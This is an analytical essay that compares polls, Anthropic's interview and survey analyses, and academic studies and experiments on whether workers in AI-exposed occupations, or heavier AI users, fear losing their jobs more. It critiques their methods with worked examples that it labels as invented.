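Polls ask everyone the same question, so they don't rely on people mentioning a worry unprompted, but their results depend heavily on which question they ask. In September, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of US workers in a Gallup poll worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier.

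Gallup has asked about this since 2017, so the rise isn't due to a change of topic. According to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, the share stayed between 13% and 17% through 2021, then rose from 15% that year to 22% in 2023. It changed little after that until it jumped to 27%.

Gallup gets a lower figure when it asks people for a prediction. In an Associated Press report on a Gallup poll from February 2026, Sanders (2026) described growing alarm among workers that new technologies would replace their jobs. LatestLY, a news site, reports that 18% of those polled thought it likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. People can worry about losing their job without thinking it likely, and the five-year limit excludes those who expect to lose it later.

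Questions about jobs in general produce much higher figures. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked US adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, and a clear majority in every age group expected fewer.

| What people were responding to | Who answered | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | US adults, June 2026 | 63% to 74%, depending on age |
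| Technology could make my job obsolete | US workers, September 2026 | 27% |
| Technology is likely to eliminate my job within five years | US workers, February 2026 | 18% |

The two Gallup surveys took place at different times, so part of the gap between 27% and 18% could reflect a rise in worry during 2026. But the 2025 results also differed, at 20% and 15%, so the wording probably accounts for much of the gap.

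Perceived job threat most resembles the Gallup question that got 18%, since both concern the person's own role, a likely loss and a limited period. But Gallup asked all its respondents directly, while the interviewees had to raise the matter themselves, so their measured rate should be lower than 18% even if they were as worried as US workers in general. For the same reason, a rate of 5% in some occupation would not show that the other 95% felt safe.

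The level also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic conducted the interviews in December 2025, between Gallup's readings of 20% and 27%. If worry has grown among Claude users as it has among US workers, the same interviews would now produce higher rates of perceived job threat.

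## How strongly worry and exposure agree across occupations, and why

In the April analysis, Anthropic found that perceived job threat rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. People in the most exposed quarter voiced this worry three times as often as people in the least exposed quarter. Both figures describe the same pattern, though the first sounds smaller.

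### The chart behind the numbers

The chart plots each occupation's observed exposure on the horizontal axis and the percentage of its respondents who indicated a job threat on the vertical axis. A green line, "a simple linear fit" according to the caption, slopes upward. In discussing the chart, the newsletter Ninzaverse lists software and web developers among the worried occupations, and elementary school teachers and clergy among the calm ones.

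Anthropic illustrates the direction of the result by comparing software engineers with elementary school teachers, but two occupations can't establish a trend. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, and these two jobs also differ in pay, type of employer and time spent with children. Adding web developers and clergy helps only a little. Even if worry were unrelated to exposure, the two highly exposed occupations would both rank above the two less exposed ones in worry one time in six, and these four weren't picked at random. A trend depends on the many occupations in between, such as accountants, nurses and sales staff.

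The report's text and caption give the slope, the ratio and the kind of line, but not the number of occupations, the number of respondents in each, or whether larger occupations count for more. They also give no confidence interval, no controls for other differences between workers, and no comparison with theoretical exposure. The same report's productivity charts do have 95% confidence intervals, and Anthropic's March comparison with growth projections weighted occupations by employment and also tried theoretical exposure.

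Without a figure for the scatter, the slope doesn't tell us how closely occupations follow the line. That depends on the correlation, r, which can be worked out from the slope and two spreads:

r = slope × (spread of exposure ÷ spread of perceived job threat)

The published slope of 0.13 is compatible with either a strong or a much weaker correlation, depending on how much perceived job threat varies across occupations. Exposure has a standard deviation of about 12 points across US occupations, though this may differ among those in the interviews. If the standard deviation of perceived job threat were 2 points, r would be 0.78 and most occupations would lie near the line. If it were 5 points, r would be 0.31, and people in many less exposed occupations would be more worried than people in highly exposed ones.

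Small samples would add to the scatter. In an occupation where 5% of all Claude users would express worry about losing their job, a sample of 100 could easily produce anything from 1% to 9%. The fitted line therefore depends on how Anthropic weighted the occupations. Without weights, a few dozen clergy would affect the line as much as several thousand developers. Weighting by number of respondents would give developers a large influence on it.

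### What the slope amounts to

Observed exposure is zero for cooks and 75% for computer programmers. On the fitted line, that difference corresponds to a 9.75-point gap in perceived job threat, so among 100 of each, about ten more programmers than cooks would say that AI threatened their role.

Anthropic doesn't give the rates for the most and least exposed quarters, but the slope and the ratio together imply them once we assume how far apart the quarters are in exposure. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the difference is 40 points. The slope then gives a gap of 5.2 points, and the only two rates that are 5.2 points apart with one three times the other are 7.8% and 2.6%. Other assumptions give other rates:

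| Assumed difference in exposure | Gap in perceived job threat | Least exposed quarter | Most exposed quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 2.6 points | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| 40 points | 5.2 points | 2.6% | 7.8% |
| 60 points | 7.8 points | 3.9% | 11.7% |

These figures are rough because they assume that the line passes through the average of each quarter. The middle row is probably close. Ninzaverse reads the report's chart by career stage as showing that about 8% of early-career respondents and 4% of senior ones perceived a threat to their jobs. In each row of the table, the average of the two rates equals the gap between them, so an overall rate between 4% and 8% would fit a difference in exposure of roughly 30 to 60 points.

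On any of these assumptions, most highly exposed respondents didn't mention a threat to their jobs (92 out of 100 in the 40-point case). Some may have been worried without mentioning it, but worry was also low when Anthropic later asked people directly. In the Economic Index Survey, 10% of respondents rated losing their job within a year as likely or very likely, and 38% of those attributed this to AI. That is about 4% of all respondents, in a sample with many programmers and managers. The question didn't capture people who expected to lose their job later, or to keep it with much less to do.

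A person's occupation is therefore a poor guide to whether they voiced a threat. If we take 1,000 people from each quarter in the 40-point case, 104 of the 2,000 voice a threat, and 78 of those (75%) belong to the more exposed group. But 92% of the more exposed group do not voice one. Across the 2,000 individuals, the correlation between belonging to that group and voicing a threat is only about 0.12, even though the occupational averages could lie exactly on the line.

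The difference between the quarters is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Even if Anthropic had used only the roughly 8,900 interviewees who stated their occupation explicitly, each quarter would contain about 2,200 people, and the 5.2-point gap would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The meaning of the difference is more uncertain.

### From correlation to awareness

Anthropic sees the result as a sign of broad awareness, if a tentative one. The argument from the chart to awareness needs four premises:

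1. Observed exposure measures how far AI has reached into an occupation's work.
2. Perceived job threat measures how worried an occupation's interviewees are about their own jobs.
3. The interviewees resemble other people in their occupation.
4. The two measures rise together because workers know how far AI has reached into their work and worry accordingly.

If all four premises hold, workers are broadly aware of AI's reach. The first is weakened because the score depends on who uses Claude, and the second because Claude can make errors when it infers occupation and worry from a conversation. The third is needed only for claims about workers in general, not for claims about Claude users. The fourth matters most, but the chart doesn't support it over other explanations, because the line would look the same whether workers' worry came from frightening headlines or careful observation.

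"Aware" can also mean at least two things. Workers might know what AI is able to do in their job, in which case worry should follow theoretical exposure at least as closely as observed exposure. Or they might know how much of the job people already do with AI, in which case observed exposure should fit better. A pharmacist who knows that a language model could handle refill requests, but has never seen one do so, would worry in the first case but not the second. Anthropic had both scores and could have tested which one worry follows more closely. Without that comparison, the statement that people's intuitions "track the usage data" is more specific than the evidence allows.

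The best support for awareness comes from the later survey, in which respondents estimated how much of their work AI could already handle without help. This reported exposure was higher in occupations with higher observed exposure and in those with higher theoretical exposure. People thus seem to have a fair sense of how exposed their job is compared with others, although the result doesn't show which kind of awareness they have.

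If this knowledge explains the worry, people who think AI can do more of their job should also be more afraid of losing it. The survey's evidence on this is mixed. Respondents in lower-income countries put the share of tasks AI could do about 10 points higher than those in high-income countries, and they were more concerned about job loss. But people who handed whole tasks to Claude most often also said AI could do more of their work, and they were more optimistic about their job security.

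### One company's data

Anthropic supplied the usage records, the interviewer and the classifier, and a shared source can create agreement between worry and exposure. Claude's training text presumably includes a lot about AI replacing programmers, so the classifier might be more likely to label an ambiguous remark as a job threat when it comes from a programmer. Anthropic could check for this by removing clues about occupation before classifying the worry, or by repeating the work with another company's model, but it reports neither check. Its caveats mention that Claude's inferences could be wrong, but not that the errors could favour the result.

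Worry and exposure also agree in a study that uses none of Anthropic's tools, which suggests that the shared source didn't produce the agreement. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. From the second wave on, they asked workers how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 21% among workers with above-median theoretical exposure and 16% among those below the median.

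So worry also rises with exposure when people fill in a questionnaire, without Claude interviewing them or classifying their answers. This is good evidence that the shared source isn't the whole explanation. The shared source may still have affected the size of the relation, which is much weaker here. The more exposed half averaged only 1.3 times as much as the less exposed half, compared with Anthropic's ratio of three.

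Some of that difference arises because the contrast between halves is smaller than the contrast between the highest and lowest quarters. If perceived job threat rose in even steps from 2.6% in the lowest quarter to 7.8% in the highest, the upper half would average twice the rate of the lower half, which is still more than the ratio of 1.3 in the other study. The two studies also measure different things. An average probability includes the small risk that many people assign to themselves even when they feel fairly safe, which raises both halves and brings the ratio closer to one. In the interviews, people had to bring up the threat themselves, and those in exposed occupations may have done so more readily. Both differences in measurement probably contribute, but nobody has measured how much.

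Hartley and colleagues' result is independent of Anthropic, but their sample isn't a perfect cross-section of workers either. For much of the survey period, until March 2026, they asked only people who used generative AI at work about job loss.

### Whether coding drives the line

A few occupations with very high exposure can determine the slope of a fitted line almost on their own. In an invented example with ten occupations, eight have exposure scores of 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 35%, and 3% of people in each voice worry about losing their jobs. The other two are programming occupations with scores of 75%, where 12% voice that worry. A straight line fitted to all ten rises by 1.3 percentage points per 10 points of exposure, the same slope as Anthropic's line, even though worry doesn't vary among the first eight.

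If the real data looked like this, programmers would worry more than others, but worry would not generally rise with exposure. Refitting the line without computer and mathematical occupations would test this. Anthropic did this for another finding in the same report, that people in high-paying jobs describe the largest productivity gains, and that finding held up. Anthropic reports no such check for perceived job threat.

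The list of highly exposed occupations is at least varied enough to make the test worthwhile. Of the ten with the highest scores, as listed by the website Dear Hueman, six lie outside computing:

| Occupation | Observed exposure |
|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 70% |
| Data entry keyers | 67% |
| Medical record specialists | 67% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 65% |
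| Sales representatives | 63% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 57% |

If workers are aware of AI's reach, these people should be about as worried as programmers, and more worried than most software staff. One market researcher in the interviews did fear replacement, but a single quotation doesn't show how common that fear is. The sample may also include too few such people to tell. In the later Economic Index Survey, about 30% of respondents worked in computing and another 23% in management, leaving less than half for all other kinds of work.

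The threefold ratio has a similar weakness. If the interviews had roughly the same mix of people, and "the top 25%" means a quarter of respondents, computing staff could nearly fill that quarter. Their scores are relatively high, averaging 33%, while more than half of all occupations score zero. The ratio could then mostly compare people who write software with people in the least exposed jobs.

The American survey is more helpful here, because coders are a small part of the US workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for about 4% of employment, so they can make up at most 8% of the more exposed half. To raise that half's average by 5 points on their own, workers in these occupations would have to put their risk of losing their job to AI at nearly 80% on average, more than 60 points above everyone else's. Even if they were twice as common in the survey as in the workforce,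 their average would have to be almost 50%. Neither figure is believable, because Hartley and colleagues found an average of 25% among all workers who used AI on the job. Worry must therefore rise with theoretical exposure outside computing too. It is still an open question whether worry also rises with observed exposure among Claude users outside computing.

### Who has a personal account

Claude's account holders probably resemble their colleagues more closely in some occupations than in others. In the later survey, computing supplied about 14 times as many respondents, relative to its share of US employment, as occupations outside computing and management. Many respondents lived outside the United States, so the exact factor means little, but the imbalance is clearly large.

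This could distort the slope in either direction. If the account holders in less exposed occupations are mostly enthusiasts, the slope is too steep. Some people may also have opened an account because they already feared for their job and wanted to retrain, which would make the slope too shallow if they were mostly in less exposed occupations and too steep if they were mostly in exposed ones.

A related problem, according to The Decoder, is that many people in low-wage jobs, like the delivery driver with an e-commerce business, use Claude for side projects rather than for their jobs. Such a driver has little reason to tell the interviewer that AI threatens deliveries, even if they follow the technology closely.

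Anthropic acknowledges self-selection in general but doesn't discuss whether it differs between occupations, which it would have to do to produce a slope. If selection accounts for most of the relation between worry and exposure, the relation should be weaker in a sample drawn from all workers. It is weaker in the American survey, but that survey also uses a different measure of exposure and a different question, so we can't attribute the smaller ratio to selection alone. A cleaner test would be to ask Anthropic's question to random samples of teachers and programmers, whether or not they use Claude.

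### Age, pay and country

People in exposed occupations differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Massenkoff and McCrory used data from just before ChatGPT's release to compare US workers in the top quarter of observed exposure with workers in zero-exposure occupations. Anthropic reports that the exposed group earned 47% more on average and was 16 percentage points more likely to be female. It also tended to be older, and 17.4% held graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. Any of these traits could produce the slope if it also made people more likely to mention a threat to their jobs.

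Age would probably flatten the line instead, because early-career users voiced worry about job loss more often than senior ones, and exposed occupations in the United States have older workers. But that age pattern may not hold among Claude users. The pattern by sex doesn't seem to. Highly exposed US occupations employ relatively many women, yet women made up only 12% of respondents in the later survey. A highly exposed Claude user may well be a young man who writes software, in which case age would steepen the line.

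The effect of pay on worry is harder to judge. A well-paid analyst has more to lose than a cook but may have savings and better prospects of another job. Anthropic charted productivity gains by pay but not perceived job threat, so there is no direct evidence on whether better-paid users worry more. Better-paid jobs also tend to involve more desk work, which is most of what a language model can do. A useful comparison would therefore be between occupations with similar pay but different exposure.

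Some of the slope would reflect where people live if exposed occupations were more common among interviewees in rich countries. In the March report on the same interviews, Anthropic found that 24.6% of people in North America voiced concern about jobs and the economy, compared with 18.2% in sub-Saharan Africa and 15.9% in Central Asia. This effect looks too small to explain the result. Even if everyone in the most exposed quarter lived in North America and everyone in the least exposed quarter lived in Central Asia, these figures would make concern about 1.5 times as common in the most exposed quarter. This is a rough estimate because the figures cover a much broader concern than perceived job threat.

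The direction of country's effect is also uncertain. When Anthropic later asked people directly about the chance of losing a job, concern was higher in lower-income countries. People in rich countries may talk more about AI and the economy in the abstract while feeling safer in their own jobs. If so, country would make the measured relation between exposure and perceived job threat weaker than it really is.

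Anthropic doesn't report adjusting for any of these traits, though it could have compared people at the same career stage in the same region. No single trait could explain the threefold ratio unless it differed greatly between the quarters and was strongly tied to worry, but several together could explain a fair part of it.

### News about coding jobs

Software engineers can hear from the news that AI threatens their jobs, without watching Claude work. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) put computer programmers at the top of its list of exposed jobs and described Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as among the most vocal in warning of disruption. The article appeared three months after the interviews, so it can't have influenced them, but such warnings were not new when it appeared. Hartley and colleagues list Amazon, Microsoft, Intel and IBM among the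 companies that have cited AI as a reason for large layoffs since 2025. Software engineers probably follow news about technology companies more closely than teachers do, and some work for these companies.

If news coverage drives the worry, people should worry more in occupations that are often in the headlines. Medical record specialists and data entry keyers should then be fairly calm, because they seldom make the news even though their exposure scores are almost as high as programmers'. Taxi drivers should be worried about driverless cars, even though Claude does very little of their work. If people instead respond to what AI does in their own job, the record specialists should be worried. Taxi drivers are a less useful test because they could see driverless cars on their own streets, and observed exposure wouldn't reflect that either. Anthropic names none of these occupations in its discussion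 of the chart and doesn't address news coverage as an explanation.

News and awareness are also hard to separate in principle. Reporters write about coding partly because AI has become good at it, so a programmer who has only read about AI may still hold an accurate belief. But if workers' worries came only from the news, they would be only as accurate as the coverage of their occupation, and the interviews would add little to what a reader of the same news already knew.

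Two of the people Anthropic quotes illustrate the difference. The software engineer who was "100% concerned" introduced the remark with "like anyone who has a white collar job these days", which sounds more like the mood of white-collar workers in general than an observation about one job. The market researcher, who had at least seen what AI could do with their work, said it had undoubtedly improved their capability before describing the fear of replacement.

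In its March report on these interviews, Anthropic made a similar distinction between displacement people had seen and displacement they expected, and it did not count news reports as first-hand experience. Most of the worry was expectation, but this doesn't settle the question, because people can base an expectation on what they have seen AI do. Claude could extend this method by recording the reason behind each perceived job threat. If the threats people explain by their own experience with AI rise with exposure about as steeply as the rest, awareness would be the better explanation. If the rise comes mainly from people who gave no reason or mentioned layoffs elsewhere, news coverage would be the better explanation.

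## Whether people who use AI more worry more

If workers worry about losing their jobs because they have seen AI do some of their work, those who use AI most should worry most. The April chart can't be used to test this because it compares occupations rather than individual workers.

A relation between occupations need not hold between individuals, and it can even run the other way. Take 1,000 developers and 1,000 teachers, and suppose that 80% of the developers but only 20% of the teachers use AI heavily:

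| Invented case | Heavy users who worry | Light users who worry | Everyone who worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 72 of 800 (9%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Teachers | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |
| Both occupations | 76 of 1,000 (7.6%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 136 of 2,000 (6.8%) |

Developers use AI more than teachers and worry about losing their jobs nearly three times as often, which is the kind of pattern Anthropic found. But in both occupations, heavy users worry less than light users. This could happen if AI threatened all developers, but those who had learned to work with it expected to keep their jobs longest.

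If a pollster asked these 2,000 people about AI use and worry but not about occupation, the results would match the bottom row, where heavy users worry more only because most of them are developers. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. To find out whether use and worry go together, researchers have to compare people who do similar work, and only some of the surveys on the subject do this.

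### Speed and fear in the interviews

In April, Anthropic compared each person's perceived job threat with how much AI had sped up their work, which is the closest it came to an individual-level test. Claude rated the speedup from each person's interview on a scale from 1 (much slower) to 7 (much faster), with 4 meaning no change.

Anthropic found a U-shaped relation between how much AI had sped up people's work and how likely they were to perceive a threat to their job. People whom AI had slowed down were relatively likely to perceive a threat. Among everyone else, perceived threat rose steadily with the speedup they described. Anthropic suggests that people become less sure of their role's future when the time their tasks take is shrinking fast. One accountant, for example, had built a tool that cut a financing task from two hours to 15 minutes. The firm now needs less of the accountant's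 time unless it has more such work to assign.

The people at the slow end included fine artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help with their own work, but feared that its spread in creative fields would make work harder to find. This fear is unlikely to have come from seeing AI do their job well. An illustrator's income depends on whether clients will accept AI images, which has little to do with the illustrator's own use of AI.

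The rising part of the curve may not support the idea that people worry because of what they see AI do. Speedup doesn't measure how much people use AI, since someone can use it all day for small gains or once a month for a large one. Claude also inferred both the speedup and the threat from the same conversation, so a person who talked at length about how powerful AI is gave it material for both. Software developers were among those who described the largest productivity gains, so the curve may partly repeat the difference between developers and other people, as in the bottom row of the invented example. Redrawing the curve for developers alone would show whether it does.

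### The June survey of Claude users

In its later Economic Index Survey, Anthropic could examine how respondents used Claude as well as what they said about it. It sampled five to 20 sessions from mid-May to early June for each of the roughly 9,700 respondents. The sessions came from ordinary chats, Claude Code (a coding tool) and Cowork (a tool for longer tasks).

Reported exposure is the share of their tasks that respondents said AI could already do alone. They chose one of five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all", and Anthropic used the midpoint of the chosen band. Reported exposure rises with observed exposure but is higher, though still lower than theoretical exposure. Anthropic says it exceeds observed exposure because not everyone in an occupation does all of its tasks, and because the survey reached people who use AI more than average. Another reason is probably that respondents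 estimated what AI could do, while observed exposure measures what people already have Claude do.

Respondents also estimated what AI would be able to do in 12 months. Nearly six in ten chose a higher band than they had for today, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks. People in highly exposed occupations expected about the same increase as everyone else, though from a higher starting level. Expecting faster change therefore probably doesn't explain the April finding that exposed workers worry more.

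Ten percent of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, slightly below the rate at which Americans lose their jobs in an ordinary year. Anthropic points out that this could still reflect unusual worry, because its respondents are mostly knowledge workers in stable employment, whose normal risk is probably below average. Respondents were more pessimistic about other people, with over a third putting the chance of a junior colleague losing their job above 60%.

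Two comparisons in the survey suggest different answers to whether seeing more of AI's abilities makes people afraid. Early-career workers reported that AI could do the largest share of their tasks, about 10 points more than people with at least 15 years of experience, and they were also the most concerned about job loss. People who used Claude in more automated ways also reported that AI could do more of their tasks, but they were more optimistic about their work.

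Anthropic measured this optimism by asking people how AI would affect six aspects of their work over the next year: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human interaction. On all six, people with a larger share of automated sessions were more likely to expect a positive effect. The differences were largest for pay and finding a new job.

This is weaker evidence that people who automate more worry less than it looks, because Anthropic counted only whether people expected a positive effect. Suppose that among people who rarely automate, 20% expect AI to improve their job security, 70% expect no effect and 10% expect harm. Among people who automate a lot, suppose the figures are 35%, 45% and 20%. The second group is more optimistic on Anthropic's measure, but its members are also twice as likely to expect harm. The same respondents had forecast their own job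 loss, and comparing those forecasts with automated use would answer the question more directly.

The share of automated sessions also describes how people use Claude, not how much they use it. Someone whose only five sessions were translation requests has an automated share of 100%, while a developer who goes back and forth with Claude all day may have a share close to zero.

Anthropic considers whether selection explains the result, since people who are already enthusiastic about AI may be the most willing to hand over whole tasks. It says it can't fully rule this out, but the estimates barely change when it controls for how long people have used Claude. Anthropic treats length of use as a stand-in for enthusiasm because it separates early adopters from late ones.

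Length of use isn't a very good measure of enthusiasm. A developer may have joined early because colleagues did, and an enthusiast may have discovered Claude last month. Controlling for length of use may therefore remove little of enthusiasm's effect. It also doesn't account for people who can delegate freely because they already feel secure and don't fear that their employer will draw conclusions from it.

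Anthropic's alternative explanation is that people who delegate more already benefit more. Among all respondents, 57% felt that AI had made their skills more valuable, and this share rose with automated use. Overall, 68% said they learned more with AI, and this share stayed about the same regardless of automated use. These are self-assessments, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people's skills can erode while they report learning more.

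### Users and non-users in a national poll

The June survey left out people who don't use Claude. Anthropic reached them through the Anthropic Public Record, the poll in which 64% of Americans feared job losses from AI. The polling company YouGov surveyed online 51,993 people aged 16 and over, and Anthropic weighted the answers to match the population by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity.

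Of those who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss from AI, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Anthropic suggests that experience with AI may show people its limitations or help them develop skills that make them harder to replace, and that other factors probably contribute.

The survey question's wording makes it a poor measure of fear for one's own job. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked those that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" about job loss as worried. A retired person who is somewhat worried about a grandchild's job prospects would therefore count, despite having no job to lose.

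The 16-point gap may have little to do with jobs. Anthropic's poll also asked about cognitive dependency, the fear that people will lose the ability to think for themselves. Among daily work users, 46% worried about it, compared with 62% of people who never used AI at work, which is also a 16-point gap. If people learned from using AI that their jobs were safe, their worry about jobs should fall more than their worry about thinking. Equal gaps look more like a general difference in attitude.

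The 6% of Americans who use AI daily both at work and in private life were less worried about every harm on the list. Anthropic similarly attributes this mainly to the outlook of early adopters. Nearly two thirds of these users said they adopt new technology early, compared with 30% of the public. The same caution should apply to the comparison of 54% with 70%.

### From education to exposure

In the poll, worry about job loss rose with education and was nearly 10 points more common among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less. Anthropic cites the April analysis to support its conclusion that the workers most worried about displacement are those whose work overlaps most with what people ask AI to do.

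This step treats education and exposure as interchangeable. They are correlated, but too weakly to support the step. If the most exposed quarter and the zero-exposure group make up 25% and 30% of the workforce, Anthropic's March figures (17.4% and 4.5% with graduate degrees) imply that about 76% of the graduate-degree holders in the two groups are in the most exposed quarter, compared with 42% of those without graduate degrees. With that 34-point difference, exposure would have to make people in the most exposed quarter almost 30 points more worried than those with zero exposure to produce a 10-point gap by education on its own.

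The estimate is rough because it leaves out workers with moderate exposure and compares graduate-degree holders with everyone else, not just with people who stopped at high school. Even so, 30 points is a very large difference. Exposure may explain part of the education gap, but highly educated people may also read more about AI or have expected their degrees to protect them.

Anthropic could have directly compared each worker's worry about job loss with the observed exposure of their occupation. It knew respondents' occupations, since it reports that educators were among the groups most worried about dependency.

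Education may also hide part of the gap in worry between users and non-users. In Hartley and colleagues' December 2024 survey wave, nearly 50% of workers with graduate degrees used generative AI at work, compared with roughly 20% of those with a high school degree or some college. If highly educated people both use AI more and worry more, then among people with the same education, daily users would probably be calmer than non-users by more than 16 points. The poll would then resemble the invented example, in which groups with more AI use worry more even though individual users worry less than non-users.

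### Fear for one's own career

The Economic Innovation Group, a US policy research organization, surveyed more than 1,500 American workers for *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*. Of these workers, 24% saw AI as a threat to their own career and 42% saw it as a threat to the availability or quality of jobs in general.

Non-users were 31 points more likely than users to see AI as a threat to jobs in general and 18 points more likely to see it as a threat to their own career. The second figure matters more here because it can't come from worry about other people's jobs. EIG suggests that using AI works like exposure therapy, by making the technology's limits obvious.

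However, EIG also found that workers who were more pessimistic in general were more likely to fear for their own careers. This fear was 9 to 15 percentage points more common among workers who were dissatisfied with their career, thought good jobs were hard to find or believed that America no longer valued hard work. EIG estimated each kind of variable's contribution by adding the variables to its model in every possible order and averaging the improvement. Beliefs account for 45% of what the model explains about own-career worry, AI use for a little under 40%, and characteristics such as age and income for most of the rest. These are shares of what the model explains, so they don't mean that AI use accounts for nearly 40% of all worry.

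The division also can't show causation, because a worker who is gloomy about the economy may both avoid AI and fear it. EIG compared use with beliefs in one model, but a short list of beliefs can't capture every reason a person distrusts a new technology.

EIG found no statistical difference by education, but this doesn't seriously contradict Anthropic's result. Anthropic's gap of nearly 10 points was between the most and least educated groups. The gap between people with and without a degree would be smaller, and a sample the size of EIG's could easily miss it. If about half of EIG's respondents lacked a degree, the margin of error on that comparison would be around 5 points.

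### Surveys in which users worry more

Other surveys of American workers suggest the opposite. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, workers who used generative AI on the job estimated, on average, a 25% chance of losing that job to it within two years, compared with 18% among those who didn't use it. Much of the difference arose because non-users were more likely to put the chance below 5% (53%, compared with 40% of users).

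Non-users answered only in March 2026, after worry had been growing for a year. The late date should have raised their average, so timing is unlikely to explain why users scored higher.

Hartley and colleagues also compared users with one another and found that the perceived chance of losing one's job rose by 3.2 percentage points for every ten additional hours of AI use per week. This comparison adjusts for gender, race, age, education and broad occupational group, which makes it the best evidence available on people who do similar work. However, the groups are as wide as "Computer and Mathematical Occupations". A programmer may use AI more than a statistician and also have more to fear, and the adjustment would not remove that difference. The effect is also modest, since doubling the median user's five hours a week would add 1.6 points to an average of 25%.

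The researchers think workers learn from experience what AI can replace, and they cite the tasks people use it for as evidence. They split users at the median level of fear. The more fearful half were more likely to use AI for technology design (18.9% versus 12.9%) and programming (16.9% versus 12.8%), but less likely to use it for writing (33.9% versus 48.5%). The researchers interpret this to mean that someone who has AI polish a draft experiences it as help, while someone who has it write a program watches it do the core of the job.

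That fits the programmers well, but these percentages compare people across occupations, so they may again reflect who the users are. Programmers use AI for programming, and they worry more anyway. Equipment maintenance was also more common among the fearful, at 9.6% versus 5.2%, even though a chatbot can't repair a machine. Testing the explanation would require comparing people within the same occupation, such as programmers who let AI write their code and programmers who use it only for documentation.

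Gallup's panel of workers gives a similar result. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis compared people who used AI daily or several times a week with those who used it a few times a month or year. In most survey waves between 2023 and early 2026, the frequent users were more than twice as likely to think technology would very likely eliminate their job within five years. The working paper behind the article, *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026), puts the difference in perceived risk at about 3 to 12.9 points, depending on which other factors the model includes.

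The link between using AI more and worrying more was up to 9 points weaker among workers who felt most strongly that their organization cared about their wellbeing. Makridis argues that frequent use makes workers wonder whether they are becoming redundant, and that a good manager can answer that question. Two workers who see AI do the same things may therefore draw different conclusions if only one knows what their employer intends.

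Employers could also cause both the use and the worry by introducing AI. Gallup found that 18% of US employees thought AI or automation was likely to eliminate their job within five years, compared with 23% in organizations that had adopted AI. Frequent users are presumably more likely to work in such organizations, and their colleagues who never use a chatbot may be just as worried about management's plans.

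### Assigning people to use ChatGPT

In all these surveys, people had chosen whether to use AI, or their employers had chosen for them. An experiment can avoid this by assigning use at random. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) did this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who all had ChatGPT accounts.

All participants improved a harsh and badly spelled email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two texts on universal basic income were, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Afterwards, they asked everyone how likely it was that AI, software or a robot would replace their job within five years.

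In the group without ChatGPT, 19.1% thought this likely. The figure was 2.7 points lower in the group with ChatGPT, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points lower to 2 points higher, so the experiment gives no sign that use raises fear and rules out a large increase. Participants who used ChatGPT became more positive about AI in general. They were 8.8 points more likely to expect people like themselves to benefit, and 10.2 points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity.

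The average may hide opposite reactions to a different risk, losing one's job to a person with better technological skills. Among participants without a university degree, ChatGPT use raised the share who feared this from about 6% to 14%, while among graduates the share fell slightly. The fear also fell among women and rose slightly among men. The researchers looked at several groups and several questions, so these differences need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. But they suggest that AI can seem threatening to people who see others using it better, even if they don't expect it to replace them.

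The treatment was also very small. The median participant finished the whole survey in 28 minutes, and the comparison group already knew something about ChatGPT. A half-hour exercise can't reproduce a year of watching AI take over one's work. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* (2025) adds that the experiment took place when few workplaces had integrated such tools, and that fear for one's own job may rise as AI improves and spreads.

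Another experiment followed people for longer. In early 2023, Noy and Zhang (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*) gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks from their own line of work and let a random half use ChatGPT for the second. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and increased both concern and excitement about what AI would do to participants' occupations.

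Both reactions had disappeared two weeks later and were still absent after two months. By then, 42% of the people who had received access were using ChatGPT in their jobs, compared with 27% of the others. The group given access was therefore still using ChatGPT more but was no more concerned than the other group. However, because usage differed by only 15 percentage points, the follow-up could have missed any effect that wasn't strong.

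### Which results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once we separate the questions that people answered and the groups that researchers compared:

| What people judged | Groups compared | More worried or less optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss from AI in general | Daily work users and non-users | Non-users |
| AI's effect on their own work, positive or not | Claude users with more and less automated use | Those with less automated use |
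| AI as a threat or an opportunity for their own career | Users of any kind and non-users | Non-users |
| The chance of losing their own job to AI within two years | Users and non-users at work | Users |
| The chance of technology eliminating their own job within five years | Frequent and infrequent users | Frequent users |
| The chance of AI or software replacing their own job within five years | People assigned to use ChatGPT or not | No clear difference |

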